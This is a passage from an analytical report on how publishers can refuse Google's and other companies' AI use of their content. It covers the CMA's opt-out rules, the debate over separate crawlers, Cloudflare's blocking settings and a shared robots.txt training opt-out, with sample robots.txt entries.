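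Publishers have to read these figures in Search Console or export them by hand, because Google has not yet added them to the API that other companies' software uses to collect search data. A more serious gap is that publishers apparently can't yet identify visitors from AI answers in their own records, which the CMA requires Google to make possible. Until they can, they know how many of these visitors arrive but not how much they are worth.

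### Top Stories inside AI Overviews

The Top Stories box, a row of news headlines with links, is one of the most valuable places for a newspaper in Google's results. Google used to keep it separate from the AI Overview but now sometimes puts it inside. In July, Press Gazette published data from NewzDash, a company that tracks news in search, on UK searches for trending news topics. A sizeable minority of the results with a Top Stories box had it inside the overview, according to Wilson-Beales.

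Google says that sites which opt out get no traffic from its AI features. Taken literally, that includes traffic from a headline in a Top Stories box inside an AI Overview. Search Engine Journal has reported that publishers who opt out may lose that place. Google hasn't confirmed this, and as of 1 December its help pages didn't explain how it treats these links.

A publisher that lost its headlines this way might not be able to rely on the ban on penalties. The ban protects opted-out sites in "general search outside of search generative AI features", so it stops covering a box that Google moves into an AI feature. Publishers could answer that a row of headlines isn't an AI answer wherever Google puts it, and that opting out of grounding shouldn't remove a plain link. The CMA's texts don't settle the matter, but they do forbid Google to frustrate the effectiveness of the controls, which gives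 the regulator a basis for stepping in.

The data covers only trending topics for which Google showed a Top Stories box, so the problem affects news publishers far more than shops or reference sites. Most of the boxes were outside AI Overviews, and a newspaper that opted out would keep its place in those. But breaking news brings many readers in a short time, and an editor can't predict where Google will put the box.

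Top Stories also makes the click data harder to interpret. If Google counts clicks on these headlines as clicks from AI features, some of the higher click-through rates come from an ordinary list of links rather than the AI text. Wilson-Beales couldn't test this and suggests that publishers search for their own best-performing stories and keep screenshots of where the links appear.

### One switch for all the AI features

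The switch works for all of Search's AI features or none. Abu-Fadel reports that Eilidh Wilson of the Professional Publishers Association, which represents British magazines, complained about this. A magazine might want to keep its links in AI Overviews, which appear at the top of ordinary results, but leave AI Mode, where people click links less often. David Buttle, who founded SPUR, a coalition of publishers on AI standards, thinks the switch will put publishers off because it also covers Discover, where summaries can be prominent.

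Google told the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) that Search is an integrated product and that people increasingly move between AI Overviews and AI Mode in a single session. The CMA accepted that separate controls for the two features could work but thought they might make the choice too complicated. Google also used its integration argument against separate click data for each feature, saying the figures would be volatile and hard to compare over time. The click data is therefore also a single total, so publishers can't use it to tell whether AI Mode sends fewer readers than AI Overviews, which many had asked to know.

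As Google adds AI to more of Search, the same opt-out will exclude a site from more of it. A publisher that opts out in 2026 accepts some loss of visibility and could lose more later without changing its choice. The CMA noted the changes Google announced in May and said it would monitor them.

The switch doesn't cover the Gemini assistant, which publishers can refuse only through Google-Extended. Publishers had asked the CMA to split that control so they could accept grounding but refuse training. Google called this "free-riding", because publishers would keep the visits while withholding the material that makes the product possible. The CMA did not require the split.

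Within Search, however, a publisher can now do what Google objected to, by leaving the switch alone and refusing training through Google-Extended. The publisher loses its links in Gemini, but for most newspapers that loss is probably small compared with the visits they get from Search.

### How many sites have opted out

Nobody has published a reliable count of the sites that have opted out, or a study of what happened to their traffic. The evidence consists of publishers' statements and the estimate, mentioned earlier, from one site that withdrew. Josh Muncke of The Economist Group said the company hadn't yet tested the controls. Carly Steven of the Daily Mail said, "It does still matter that we're on the surfaces where users are."

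A rough calculation helps explain the reluctance. Suppose a newspaper gets 1 million clicks a month from Google and 8 percent of them come from AI answers, about the share in Agarwal and Sen's experiment. Opting out would put those 80,000 clicks at risk. If a quarter of those readers click the newspaper's ordinary search result instead, the newspaper loses 60,000 visits. At two cents a visit, it loses $1,200 a month in revenue.

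A newspaper that opts out alone gets little in return, because an AI Overview written from other sites still appears above its listing. If most news sites opted out together, Google would have much less news to draw on, and its answers would get worse or appear less often. But each publisher does better if it stays while the others leave, because it then gets the links they gave up. An opt-out that publishers use one at a time can therefore fail to restore their traffic even if it works as designed.

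The opt-out may be most useful to publishers in bargaining. The CMA hopes that publishers who can refuse will be able to negotiate payment from Google. Some told the regulator that a threat to opt out would not be credible, because AI Overviews are now too prominent to leave. Buttle believes that Google aims to send publishers just enough visitors to keep them in voluntarily, without offering them anything else in return. Google has been making links in its AI answers more prominent, and says that use of Preferred Sources, which lets users pick favourite publishers, has grown sevenfold this year. Both changes help publishers, but also mean they would lose more by opting out.

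The CMA has told Parliament that it will watch whether the requirement affects what publishers earn, and that it is ready to work on payment for content if the controls aren't enough. It plans to look at new deals between Google and publishers as a sign of whether the publishers' bargaining position has improved.

Better figures on the opt-out should come from Google, whose compliance reports to the CMA must include data on how publishers use each control. The CMA expects to require Google to publish at least a summary. Low use would be hard to interpret, because publishers could be content with the AI answers or could dislike them but feel unable to opt out. The CMA therefore also intends to ask publishers directly what keeps them from using the controls.

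## Whether Google should run separate crawlers

Googlebot still fetches pages from sites that use the Search Console opt-out, so those sites rely on Google to keep the pages out of its AI answers. Cloudflare and several publishers wanted the CMA to order Google to separate its crawlers. Google would then run one crawler for its search index and at least one other for AI, so sites could block the AI crawler themselves while still admitting the search crawler.

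The CMA rejected separation twice in 2026, mainly because of the cost. Separate crawlers would make it easier for publishers to refuse Google's AI, and more of them probably would. But Google would still have a copy of every page its search crawler fetched, and someone would still have to make sure it didn't use those copies for AI.

### What would change at the website

In its response to the CMA's consultation, Cloudflare (2026) suggested that the crawlers identify themselves with names such as Googlebot-search and Googlebot-train. Suppose a newspaper wants readers from search but doesn't want its articles used for AI. With the opt-out, Googlebot still collects each article, and Google has to check the newspaper's settings before using it in an AI answer. With separate crawlers, the newspaper can let Googlebot-search collect its articles and use its firewall to block Googlebot-train.

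The version the CMA examined had three crawlers: one for search indexing, one for training and fine-tuning, and one for grounding. A newspaper could then block only the training crawler and keep its links in AI answers by admitting the grounding crawler. If it blocked both, it would lose those links, as it does with the opt-out. Cloudflare's proposal applies to future crawling, so Google would not have to remove anything from models it has already trained.

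### Why publishers want it

A publisher's server records every crawler's visit. DMG Media, the Daily Mail's owner, argues in *CMA proposed conduct requirements in respect of Google's general search services* that separate crawlers would let it see immediately when and how often Google collected its articles for each purpose. With an opt-out, it has to wait for whatever figures Google provides. Guardian Media Group's *GMG response* adds that most publishers already have systems for monitoring bots.

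These records would be less useful for setting a price than DMG Media hopes, because a single crawl can supply many AI answers, as the Guardian's owner points out. A publisher that wanted to charge by use would still need Google's figures.

The argument about bargaining is stronger. A service such as Cloudflare's lets a publisher admit, block or charge many companies' AI crawlers in one place. DMG Media says that Google will always be a "special case" in such a system while it uses one crawler that publishers can't realistically block. If Google had a separate AI crawler, a site that blocks all AI crawlers would block Google's too, without needing a setting in Search Console. Google would then be refused by the same sites as OpenAI and might have to pay some of them for access.

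Cloudflare says separate crawlers would be fairer to publishers and smaller AI companies, but the change would also help its own business. It sells tools for blocking or charging crawlers, and its customers would have another important crawler to use them on.

Not all publishers asked for immediate separation. Palmieri and Hufnagel name the News Media Association, which represents British newspapers, among the supporters of separate crawlers. But in its submission, the association accepted that the CMA had to act proportionately, and asked it to commit to ordering separation quickly if Google's controls failed. Several participants at roundtables in February wanted separate crawlers from the start, according to Shaping Competition in the Digital Age, a group of academics that responded to the consultation.

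### How OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft crawl

OpenAI uses GPTBot to collect training data, OAI-SearchBot to build its search index and ChatGPT-User to fetch pages needed to answer a user's question. Anthropic divides the work similarly among ClaudeBot, Claude-SearchBot and Claude-User. Cloudflare cites both companies as proof that using separate crawlers is already standard industry practice.

OpenAI and Anthropic show that separate crawlers are possible, but they had a reason to adopt them that Google lacks. Many sites refuse to let their content be used to train these companies' models. If OpenAI used one crawler for everything, those sites would block it and disappear from its search index too. Google gains access by using one crawler, because sites that would block an AI crawler allow Googlebot for the sake of search.

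Sources disagree about whether Microsoft separates its search and AI crawlers. The Association of Online Publishers told the CMA that it does, while Cloudflare's Palmieri and Hufnagel say that its Bingbot does both jobs, as Googlebot does. Microsoft told the CMA that requiring separation would be disproportionate. That objection makes more sense if Cloudflare is right, because Microsoft would then have reason to fear a similar order. DMG Media says that Microsoft lets publishers control whether its grounding service uses their content. Microsoft's approach therefore seems closer to Google's, with a shared crawler and controls that the company runs, than to OpenAI's.

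### Why the CMA refused

In January the Competition and Markets Authority described crawler separation as a "potentially equally effective intervention". Palmieri and Hufnagel left out "potentially" when they quoted the phrase, but the omission turned out not to matter much, because the June decision called separation and improved controls "comparably effective remedies".

This counted against separation because the CMA has to choose the less onerous of two remedies that would work equally well. Supporters therefore had to show that separation would work better or be no more onerous.

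In January, the CMA thought that requiring separate crawlers would cost Google and other companies more than improved controls would, and would carry a greater risk of "unintended consequences". Google had estimated its direct costs at over £150 million a year, including developing a separate index and the systems to control which products could read it. It expected further costs from retraining its models, and said the work would take engineers away from competing with other AI assistants. Google warned the CMA that its estimates were "directional only".

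The CMA made its own rough check by scaling up Common Crawl's electricity use, and concluded that the extra crawling would cost Google £30–45 million a year in power. That figure assumes the AI crawler would fetch images and scripts as well as text, which makes up only about 2 percent of the data on a typical page. A text-only crawler would use a small fraction of the power but would be less useful to Google, whose models also work with images.

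Guardian Media Group replied that £150 million is small for a company with revenue of over $346 billion a year. Google could afford this sum, which is about 0.06 percent of its annual revenue, but the CMA's test compares the costs of different remedies, so Google's wealth doesn't affect the comparison.

DMG Media compares the £150 million with £3.5 million a year for the CMA's preferred rules. This is a mistake, because the £3.5 million covers only the duties on data and attribution. The CMA did not publish a figure for the opt-out itself, so the difference is unknown, though it was probably still large. When Google (2026) announced in March that it was developing an opt-out anyway, the CMA took this as a sign that building one would not be very onerous.

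DMG Media also argued that Google, which already has at least 24 crawlers, could manage another. Eight of the 24 fetch pages only when a user triggers them. The Competition and Markets Authority replied that Google's crawlers other than Googlebot are too small to be a useful comparison. Googlebot made about half of all web crawls in May 2025, compared with 3.3 percent for Google's image crawler and 4.3 percent for all its other crawlers combined.

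### A new name or a second index

Cloudflare says separation is technically straightforward, while Google calls it an "extreme structural remedy". They disagree so widely partly because they mean different things by separation. Cloudflare says Google would mainly need to give its crawlers distinct names. Google estimated the cost of a second index, with its own storage and rules about which products may use it.

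If Google only gave its crawlers separate names, publishers could block the AI crawler, but Google could still store everything it collected in one place. Its AI systems could then use the search crawler's copy of an article unless Google's internal rules prevented it, and the opt-out also relies on such rules. A separate index for AI would be a better safeguard because an auditor could search it for articles from a newspaper that had blocked the AI crawler. Finding any would be evidence that Google had broken the rules.

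New crawler names would therefore cost little but offer publishers little more assurance than the opt-out. A second index would offer more, but Google says it would cost over £150 million a year. Cloudflare weakens its case by combining the low cost of new names with the benefits of a second index.

### The load on websites

Google argued that running separate crawlers could double the crawling on sites that want to appear in both search and AI. That would happen only if the AI crawler crawled as much as Googlebot. The CMA assumed an increase of 30 percent, because OpenAI's crawlers operated at about 30 percent of Googlebot's scale in July 2025.

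From this it estimated that other companies, mainly websites and their hosts, would pay at least £25–50 million a year to send the extra data. The lower figure comes from the following steps:

1. Google's index holds about 100 million gigabytes, and the CMA assumed that the extra crawler would fetch 30 percent of that amount, or 30 million gigabytes, each month.
2. At $0.12 per gigabyte, a list price from Google's own cloud service, this costs $3.6 million a month or $43 million a year.
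3. The CMA converted this to pounds, assumed no cost in the first of five years and discounted the rest, which brought the yearly average down to around £25 million.

The higher figure assumes twice as much data.

These sums are large in total but tiny for each site. Google's index covers hundreds of billions of pages. Even if it held only 100 billion, the higher estimate would come to £500 a year for a site with a million average pages. Crawlers visit newspaper sites more than most, but Guardian Media Group expects an extra crawler to add minimal cost on its own site. The CMA is right that small costs add up, but that is a weak reason to deny the remedy to publishers who expect little extra cost themselves.

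DMG Media and Cloudflare suggest that the crawling load could fall, because sites would block the AI crawler. That could happen only if Googlebot now makes many visits purely for AI, and there is little sign that it does. Data submitted to the CMA showed that Googlebot crawled about as much between November 2024 and July 2025 as it did before AI Overviews spread widely. The load would probably stay about the same for sites that blocked the AI crawler, and it would rise for those that allowed it.

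Google could avoid much of the extra crawling by fetching a page once and sharing the copy whenever a site allows both crawlers. The CMA's estimate doesn't account for this. But sharing copies would make it harder to keep the two collections separate.

### Pages that Google already has

DMG Media claims that separation removes the risk of Google recombining data, since Google would never collect content for AI if the publisher refused. This is the weakest part of its case, because a newspaper's article would still be in the search index, where the newspaper wants it. Google could ground an answer on that copy or train a model on it without sending any crawler to the site.

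The Competition and Markets Authority recognised this in January, when it wrote that separation would need other rules to stop Google from recombining data or using it for wider purposes. OpenAI's separate crawlers have the same limitation. A site that blocks GPTBot but admits OAI-SearchBot trusts OpenAI not to train on what its search crawler collects.

Google can also get articles without crawling the publisher's site. Movement for an Open Web, a group that campaigns against Google's market power, notes that the CMA has identified five ways Google gathers publishers' content, and crawling is just one. A newspaper that blocked an AI crawler would still need a rule, like the one the CMA has imposed, to stop Google from getting the same articles in other ways.

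### What an outsider could check

Supporters say that publishers could police separate crawlers themselves, whereas an opt-out leaves publishers dependent on the CMA indefinitely. The table shows what a publisher could find out without help from Google or the CMA.

| What the publisher wants to know | With Google's opt-out | With separate crawlers |
|---|---|---|
| Whether Google collected the page for AI | No, since Googlebot collects for every purpose | Yes, for visits by the AI crawler |
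| Whether Google used the search copy in an AI answer | Sometimes, if the answer links to the page or repeats something only that page contains | Sometimes, by the same signs |
| Whether Google trained a model on the page | No | No |
| Whether refusing AI hurt the site's ranking | Rarely, since rankings change for many reasons | Rarely, for the same reason |

Separate crawlers would help show which Google program fetched a page, but publishers care more about what Google does with the page. The Competition and Markets Authority made much the same point in June, when it wrote that separation "would still require monitoring of Google's systems".

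DMG Media replies that the monitoring would be lighter. It points out that competition authorities usually prefer structural remedies in merger cases because they are lasting and easy to enforce. But those remedies typically require a company to sell part of its business. Google would own both crawlers and both sets of data, so it would still have an incentive to combine them.

### Where search ends

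If Google ran separate crawlers, someone would also have to decide which uses count as search. Google uses language models to rank pages as well as to write answers, and its AI answers depend on the same ranking systems as its links. If Google trained a model on pages collected by the search crawler to improve ranking, and then used that model to write AI Overviews, publishers who had blocked the AI crawler would still have contributed to the answers.

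Google told the CMA that having to maintain a hard distinction between the two kinds of model would probably force it to keep duplicates. Guardian Media Group inferred from the word "maintain" that the models were still separate at the time. The News Media Association argues that the two tasks are different anyway, because ranking finds and orders documents, while a generative model composes new text. Cloudflare thinks Google should be required to duplicate its models if necessary.

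The publishers are probably right that Google could keep the models apart, at some cost. But using a separately named crawler wouldn't determine where the boundary between them should be, and the controls the CMA chose have the same problem. Google confirmed to the CMA that it could exclude pages withheld through Google-Extended when fine-tuning models used "exclusively" to generate AI answers in Search. That description might not cover a model that also ranks results. Whichever remedy applies, the CMA will have to look at what each model does.

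### Separation as a fallback

The CMA's comparison of the opt-out with separate crawlers is least convincing on how many publishers would use each. It treated them as comparably effective because both would let publishers refuse AI use of their content. It also thought controls could achieve its aim without the outside tools and marketplaces that separate crawlers would support. But many publishers already block AI crawlers, while few seem to have used Google's opt-out. Some of that gap comes from fear of losing links, which separate crawlers would not remove. The rest may come from having to treat Google differently from every other company, and separate crawlers would help with that.

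Guardian Media Group accepted that the CMA was unlikely to change its mind and offered its arguments in case the controls failed. It wanted the regulator to define how and when it would move to a "plan B". The CMA said that, if needed, it would work on further measures to secure "a fair exchange of value" between Google and publishers. It did not name separation as the next step, and the measures could be rules on payment that leave Googlebot as it is.

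## Cloudflare's blocking rules and the shared training signal

On 1 July 2026, four weeks after the CMA declined to order separate crawlers, Cloudflare tried to push Google to adopt them. It announced that from 15 September, any site on its network that blocked AI training would also block Googlebot, because Google uses Googlebot for both search and training. Cloudflare dropped the plan when that date arrived. A site on Cloudflare can now refuse training through robots.txt and still admit Googlebot, but it depends on Google to honour the refusal.

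In October, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic said they would support a single robots.txt entry that lets a site refuse AI training by all four companies. The entry will not keep a site's pages out of AI Overviews. Google and Microsoft plan to start following it in early 2027.

### How a network can refuse a crawler

A newspaper that uses Cloudflare directs its web address to Cloudflare's servers rather than its own. When a browser or crawler requests an article, the request reaches Cloudflare first. Cloudflare tries to identify the sender, checks the newspaper's settings, and either supplies the page or returns an error. A crawler that gets the error can't collect the article for indexing or training, and the request never reaches the newspaper's own server.

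According to Rijo, Cloudflare acknowledged in September that robots.txt can't identify a crawler, determine its purpose or "stop a crawler that ignores it".

Cloudflare can identify and block many crawlers, but it can't detect their purpose. It can block a training-only crawler without affecting search, but it has to allow all of Googlebot's uses or none.

### Search, Agent and Training

Since July 2025 Cloudflare had offered a one-click setting called "Block AI bots". It covered crawlers that only collected training data, so it left Googlebot alone. A year later Lee and Becker, in *Your site, your rules*, announced three categories that customers on every plan, including the free one, can control separately:

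- **Search** bots collect or index pages in order to answer questions about them later.
- **Agent** bots act for a person, usually in real time. They include ChatGPT-User, and Gemini or Claude when they operate a Chrome browser.
- **Training** bots take content to train or fine-tune a model.

Cloudflare now lists a bot under every behaviour it shows. Googlebot falls under both Search and Training.

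The Search category is broad enough to include AI answers. Google builds its index to answer questions later, whether with a list of links or an AI Overview, and Lee and Becker call Google's search a "full answer engine". They add that owners should expect visits or other fair compensation from Search bots, but an owner who thinks AI Overviews send too few visits can't use these controls to refuse only the overviews. Cloudflare's dispute with Google over Googlebot was therefore about training, which publishers could already refuse through Google-Extended, and only indirectly about the AI answers that reduce their readership.

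### The July plan to block Googlebot

Cloudflare announced two changes for 15 September. By default, new sites would block Training and Agent bots on pages with advertisements and allow Search bots on all pages. Cloudflare would also apply to each mixed-use crawler the strictest rule set for any of its purposes. A newspaper that allowed Search and blocked Training would therefore block Googlebot, as well as Apple's Applebot and Microsoft's Bingbot.

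Together, these changes could have deprived a new publisher of most of its search visitors without any decision on its part. If all its articles carried ads, the default would have blocked Googlebot from all of them. Lee and Becker justified the default by saying that an ad is a sign that the owner wants a person to see the page. That is a fair reason to block agents, but pages with ads are also where a publisher most needs readers from Google.

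Accounts differ on who would have been affected. Lee and Becker wrote that the new defaults would apply to new domains, and the strictest-rule change to any customer that had chosen to block training. Search Engine Journal noted that these customers included sites that had turned on the older "Block AI bots" setting, which didn't affect Googlebot at the time. SEO Sherpa's *Cloudflare Adds New Ways to Identify and Manage AI Crawlers* reported that the defaults would also apply to existing free-plan customers who had never adjusted their settings. If so, many small sites could have blocked Googlebot without their owners knowing they had a choice. Cloudflare promised to notify customers, who could opt out in their settings before the deadline.

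Some sites reportedly lost their indexing in August, but the evidence is anecdotal. The strictest-rule change had not yet taken effect, so it can't have been the direct cause. An owner who blocked Googlebot by hand while preparing for the change would have seen the same result.

The plan was a far greater threat to Cloudflare's customers than to Google. About 17 percent of sites on Cloudflare block AI training, according to Rijo, and a little over a fifth of the web's domains use Cloudflare. If all those sites had kept their settings, Googlebot would have lost access to roughly one domain in 30, while each site would have lost search crawling by both Google and Bing.

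Most owners would presumably have changed their settings first. Under 1 percent of Cloudflare's sites block search crawlers, so even if all of those also block training, at least 94 percent of the sites that refuse training still allow search crawlers. The 17 percent that refuse training may also include sites whose owners accepted a suggested setting without much thought.

### What Cloudflare writes in robots.txt

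Cloudflare already wrote robots.txt entries for customers who wanted help with the file. In 2025 it introduced Content Signals, which state what an operator may do with a page after its crawler has fetched it. There were three signals, according to Search Engine Land's *Cloudflare offers way to block AI Overviews*: `search` for ordinary search results, `ai-input` for AI answers and `ai-train` for training. The idea also appeared as a possible internet standard in the IETF's *AIPREF Content Signals* (2025). (The IETF, or Internet Engineering Task Force, develops many of the internet's technical standards.)

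In July 2026 Cloudflare began testing a fourth signal, `use`, with three levels. An operator may keep nothing (`immediate`), may index the page, quote excerpts and link back (`reference`), or may summarise and reproduce it (`full`). Customers who let Cloudflare manage their robots.txt file then had these lines at the top of it:

```
User-agent: *
Content-Signal: search=yes,ai-train=no,use=reference
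Allow: /
```

The asterisk means the rules apply to all crawlers. The middle line permits search and disallows training. It also implicitly disallows AI summaries, because `reference` does not cover them, though it omits `ai-input`, the signal intended for AI answers.

These lines probably have no effect on Google. Sasson (2026) points out in *Google, Microsoft and OpenAI will honour one AI training opt-out* that Google's software ignores any line in robots.txt that it doesn't recognise. When Content Signals came out, it was unclear whether Google would follow them.

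Cloudflare's next tool relied on names that AI companies already look for. On 21 August Lee, in *Say it once*, introduced Bot Preference Sync, which copies a customer's choices for Search, Agent and Training into robots.txt. Lee's sample for a site that allows Search and refuses Training uses placeholder names. With real ones, the lines would look roughly like this:

```
User-agent: GPTBot
User-agent: ClaudeBot
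User-agent: Google-Extended
Disallow: /
```

The entry names Google-Extended instead of Googlebot, so the site stays in Google's search results. Cloudflare puts the new lines above the file's existing contents, so the owner's rules remain, and it updates the names as new crawlers appear.

The tool is meant to stop a site's robots.txt from contradicting its firewall. An owner might disallow a crawler in robots.txt but forget to block it at the firewall, and Lee writes that some crawlers treat such a mismatch as grounds for ignoring the request. But the tool can also create a mismatch, because it works by category and doesn't account for a customer's more complex firewall rules. If a newspaper has licensed its archive to one AI company and admits that company's crawler through a custom rule, the generated robots.txt may still disallow it. The newspaper would have to turn the tool off and write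 the file itself.

Lee also replaced the defaults Cloudflare had announced in July. New customers who say they earn money from pages with ads now start with a robots.txt file that opts them out of AI training but leaves them in search. Other new customers start with no blocks.

### Four conditions for mixed-use crawlers

In the same post, Lee offered companies such as Google a way to keep a single crawler. Cloudflare would admit a mixed-use crawler to sites that refuse training if its operator met four conditions. Google met some of them better than others:

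| Cloudflare's condition | What Google offered by mid-September |
|---|---|
| Follow a refusal of training in robots.txt | Google-Extended |
| Let sites opt out of AI summaries | The Search Console opt-out, open to all site owners since about 1 September |
| Show which pages were made available for training, and how pages did in search | Search figures in Search Console, but apparently no page-by-page record for training |
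| Show publicly that refusing training does not hurt a site in search | A statement that Google-Extended is not a ranking signal |

Of the conditions, the training record would have helped publishers most, because it would have given them information they can't get from their own server logs. But it would list the pages "made available" for training, not the pages Google trained on. Google could compile that list by checking which sites had refused Google-Extended, without showing anyone its training data.

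Google's assurance about rankings is also weaker evidence than the condition seems to require. Google has said what its ranking systems are designed to do, which is useful, but publishers have to take its word for it. A company can show that refusing training doesn't hurt a site by publishing a comparison of similar sites that did and didn't refuse.

Lee said Cloudflare's view of mixed-use crawlers had not changed, but added that there was "more than one way to approach Transparency". Cloudflare had wanted companies to split each of these crawlers into three in July, but seven weeks later it was prepared to accept disclosure instead.

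### The four Training settings

On 15 September Cloudflare completed the change by giving the label "Accountable" to the mixed-use crawlers of Apple, Google and Microsoft. Site owners now choose among four settings for Training:

| Setting | Googlebot | Crawlers used only for training, such as GPTBot |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | Gets in | Get in |
| Disallow AI Training | Gets in for search, while robots.txt asks Google not to train | Blocked on the whole site |
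| Block on pages with ads | Blocked on pages where Cloudflare detects an ad | Blocked on the same pages |
| Block | Blocked on the whole site | Blocked on the whole site |

A site owner who chooses Allow can still disallow Google-Extended in their own robots.txt file, and a separate firewall rule can still block a crawler that the setting would allow.

Cloudflare created the "Disallow AI Training" setting because of the three Accountable crawlers. It blocks all other training crawlers. Cloudflare moved existing training blocks to the new setting, so sites that had used "Block AI bots" continued to allow Googlebot unless their owners chose otherwise.

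On 15 September, the two settings with "Block" in their names began to apply to mixed-use crawlers. For a newspaper with ads on every article, "Block on pages with ads" now shuts Googlebot out of nearly the whole site, leaving little except ad-free pages such as the contact page. The July version of Cloudflare's help page *Block AI Bots* added to the confusion because it was still online after the September change. It listed three settings instead of four and included a warning that any block on training would shut out Googlebot.

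Microsoft received the Accountable label before it met Cloudflare's first condition, apparently because it planned to meet it. Southern (2026) reported in *Cloudflare Lets Sites Disallow AI Training Without Blocking Googlebot* that Google and Apple already honoured refusals of training, but Bingbot's support for a refusal in robots.txt was still to come. A site that chose Disallow AI Training in September therefore admitted Bingbot and published a request that Microsoft was not yet reading.

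Under Disallow AI Training, Cloudflare does not block the Accountable crawlers. Googlebot still collects the article, and Google decides whether to train on it. The setting means owners don't need to know about Google-Extended, and Cloudflare's Radar site publishes examples of how AI operators behave. But a newspaper could have sent Google the same refusal in 2023 by adding two lines to robots.txt.

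### One entry for refusing training

A site that wanted to refuse training by every AI company used to need a separate entry for each one, and had to add more as new crawlers appeared. On 30 October Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that they would support a common entry. The proposal comes from an engineer at Anthropic. Kelley, in *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal*, keeps the ordinary format of robots.txt but puts the name of a purpose where the name of a crawler would go. Rijo (2026), in *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out*, reproduces Kelley's example:

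```
User-Agent: __usage_ai-training
Disallow: /
Allow: /press-kit/
```

The site allows training on its press kit and refuses it on everything else. Where two rules cover the same page, the one with the longer path applies, as elsewhere in robots.txt. A newspaper could likewise refuse training on its investigations and permit it on its press releases.

The format is easier to adopt than Content Signals. Programs that read robots.txt can already look up a name and follow the rules under it, so an AI company only needs to add one more name. A new kind of line, such as `Content-Signal`, requires new software, and older programs skip it.

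Site owners have to add the entry explicitly. Sasson explains that an asterisk, which normally applies to all crawlers, never matches the new name. A site that bans every crawler from every page therefore hasn't set a shared preference about training, and neither has a site that lists AI crawlers one by one. Those individual entries still work for the companies they name.

Microsoft is an exception. Sites have been able to limit Microsoft's use of their content for AI with the page tags NoArchive and NoCache. Microsoft will start following the shared entry on 1 February 2027 and stop treating the tags as AI opt-outs on 1 March, so both will work for a month. Site owners who rely on the tags and don't hear about the change could end up permitting training.

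The other companies gave less definite dates. Google plans to start in early 2027. OpenAI's *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences* promises support "in the coming months" and describes the effort as voluntary. Kelley wrote that Anthropic had begun building support. Publishers can add the entry now, but none of the four companies had begun to follow it by the time of the announcement. Apple, Amazon and Meta, which also crawl for training, were not part of the announcement.

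### How it works with Google-Extended

Google plans to treat a refusal under the shared name as a refusal of Google-Extended, as Schwartz reports, unless the site's robots.txt file mentions Google-Extended separately. In that case the specific entry decides what Google does. The possible combinations are easy to confuse:

| Entries in robots.txt | Effect at Google | Effect at Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic |
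|---|---|---|
| Google-Extended refused, no shared entry | No training, no grounding in the Gemini app | None |
| Shared entry refused, Google-Extended not mentioned | No training, no grounding in the Gemini app | No training |
| Shared entry refused, Google-Extended allowed | Training and Gemini grounding permitted | No training |

A site that uses the entry asks all four companies not to train on its pages, but at Google it also loses its links in the Gemini app, which the entry's name does not suggest. To keep those links, the site has to allow Google-Extended by name, which also permits training. Google had already refused to separate training from Gemini links when publishers asked through the CMA, and the shared signal still combines them.

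The rule about specific entries also lets a publisher that wants clicks from Gemini make an exception for Google while refusing every other company. If many publishers do this, Google will have more training data than its rivals, even though the signal was supposed to apply equally to all AI companies.

Microsoft, by contrast, lets sites refuse training, grounding or both and remain eligible for Bing's results, according to Schwartz (2026) in *Microsoft Bing Separates AI Training From AI Search Grounding With New Controls*. A newspaper can therefore refuse training and keep its links in Microsoft's AI answers.

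### Why AI Overviews are unaffected

The shared training signal does not affect AI Overviews. Google writes them by grounding, which draws on articles in its search index, and a site that refuses training stays in that index. Google-Extended does not affect AI Overviews either, for the same reason.

A publisher's refusal should still limit the training of the models behind the overviews, because Google now offers Google-Extended as a control over that training too. But a model that has never trained on a newspaper's articles can still summarise one well when Google supplies the text.

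A publisher that wants to stay in Google's ordinary results but out of all its AI must therefore opt out of training and Gemini in robots.txt, and out of AI Overviews and AI Mode in Search Console.

Cooper (2026), in *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means*, observes that the shared training signal has no entry for search, although Google and Microsoft, which run almost the entire web search market, both support the signal. With such an entry, a site could have used two entries to state that it accepted search and refused training. A robots.txt file that admits Googlebot implies much the same thing, but it lets Google decide what counts as search.

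### The unfinished standard

The companies' signal is a quicker alternative to work that has been going on at the IETF for nearly two years. The IETF's AI Preferences (AIPREF) working group is trying to agree on categories of AI use and on a way for websites to accept or refuse each one. Cooper, who runs the Knight-Georgetown Institute, reports that Google, Microsoft and Anthropic have participated actively and that OpenAI has contributed little.

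The group has adopted two drafts, meaning that its members broadly agreed to develop them. *AI Preference Attachment* (Illyes and Thomson, 2026) describes how a site would publish its preferences, either in a `Content-Usage` line in robots.txt or in information that its server sends with each page, which could also cover a photograph or a PDF. *AI Preference Vocabulary* (Keller and Thomson, 2026) defines the categories, but carries a warning in capital letters that its contents don't reflect the group's consensus.

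According to Cooper, the group has nearly settled its definition of "AI training", apart from some wording, and after a more heated debate has provisionally agreed on most of a definition of "search". It is still arguing about how to define uses that happen after training, for which members have tried names including "AI use", "inference" and "grounding". AI Overviews raise this difficulty because Google retrieves pages much as a search engine does, then writes text that can replace them.

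Kelley's draft uses the training definition and leaves the rest for later. It has no formal standing at the IETF, where anyone can submit a draft and people submit more than 1,000 a year. The group may adopt it, merge it into the existing work or do neither. Cooper thinks this may not matter much, because an entry that the biggest companies follow can become the usual method without anyone's approval.

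That could make the later argument about grounding harder for publishers to win, because the companies have now met the most widely shared demand and have less reason to hurry over the rest. But the format would be easy to extend. If the group agrees on a definition of grounding, sites could add a second name beside the first in robots.txt without having to learn a new system.

European rules may give the signal some force. Most of the largest American and European AI companies have signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which commits them to respecting preferences that websites publish in machine-readable form. Google says the proposed signal fits the code. A signatory that announced support for the signal and then trained on pages whose publishers had used it to refuse training would have to explain itself to regulators as well as publishers. However, the code is voluntary,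 and someone would first have to discover the breach.

### Who gave way

Cloudflare backed down over Googlebot. In July it wanted to put Google at a disadvantage for using the same crawler for search and AI, but in September it gave that crawler a favourable label. It had little choice as the deadline approached, because the first people harmed would have been customers who had clicked a button to block AI.

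Google gave up less. It had honoured Google-Extended since 2023 and had built the Search Console opt-out while the CMA was preparing to require one, so reading one more name in robots.txt was a small addition. Google told Schwartz that it acted after feedback from "publishers, civil society and regulators", and it has published nothing showing that Cloudflare's threat was decisive. The threat may still have contributed, since Google joined Cloudflare's arrangement on the day the block was due.

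Microsoft changed the most. It agreed to follow refusals in robots.txt, set a date, and offered a choice about grounding that Google still doesn't offer for Gemini.

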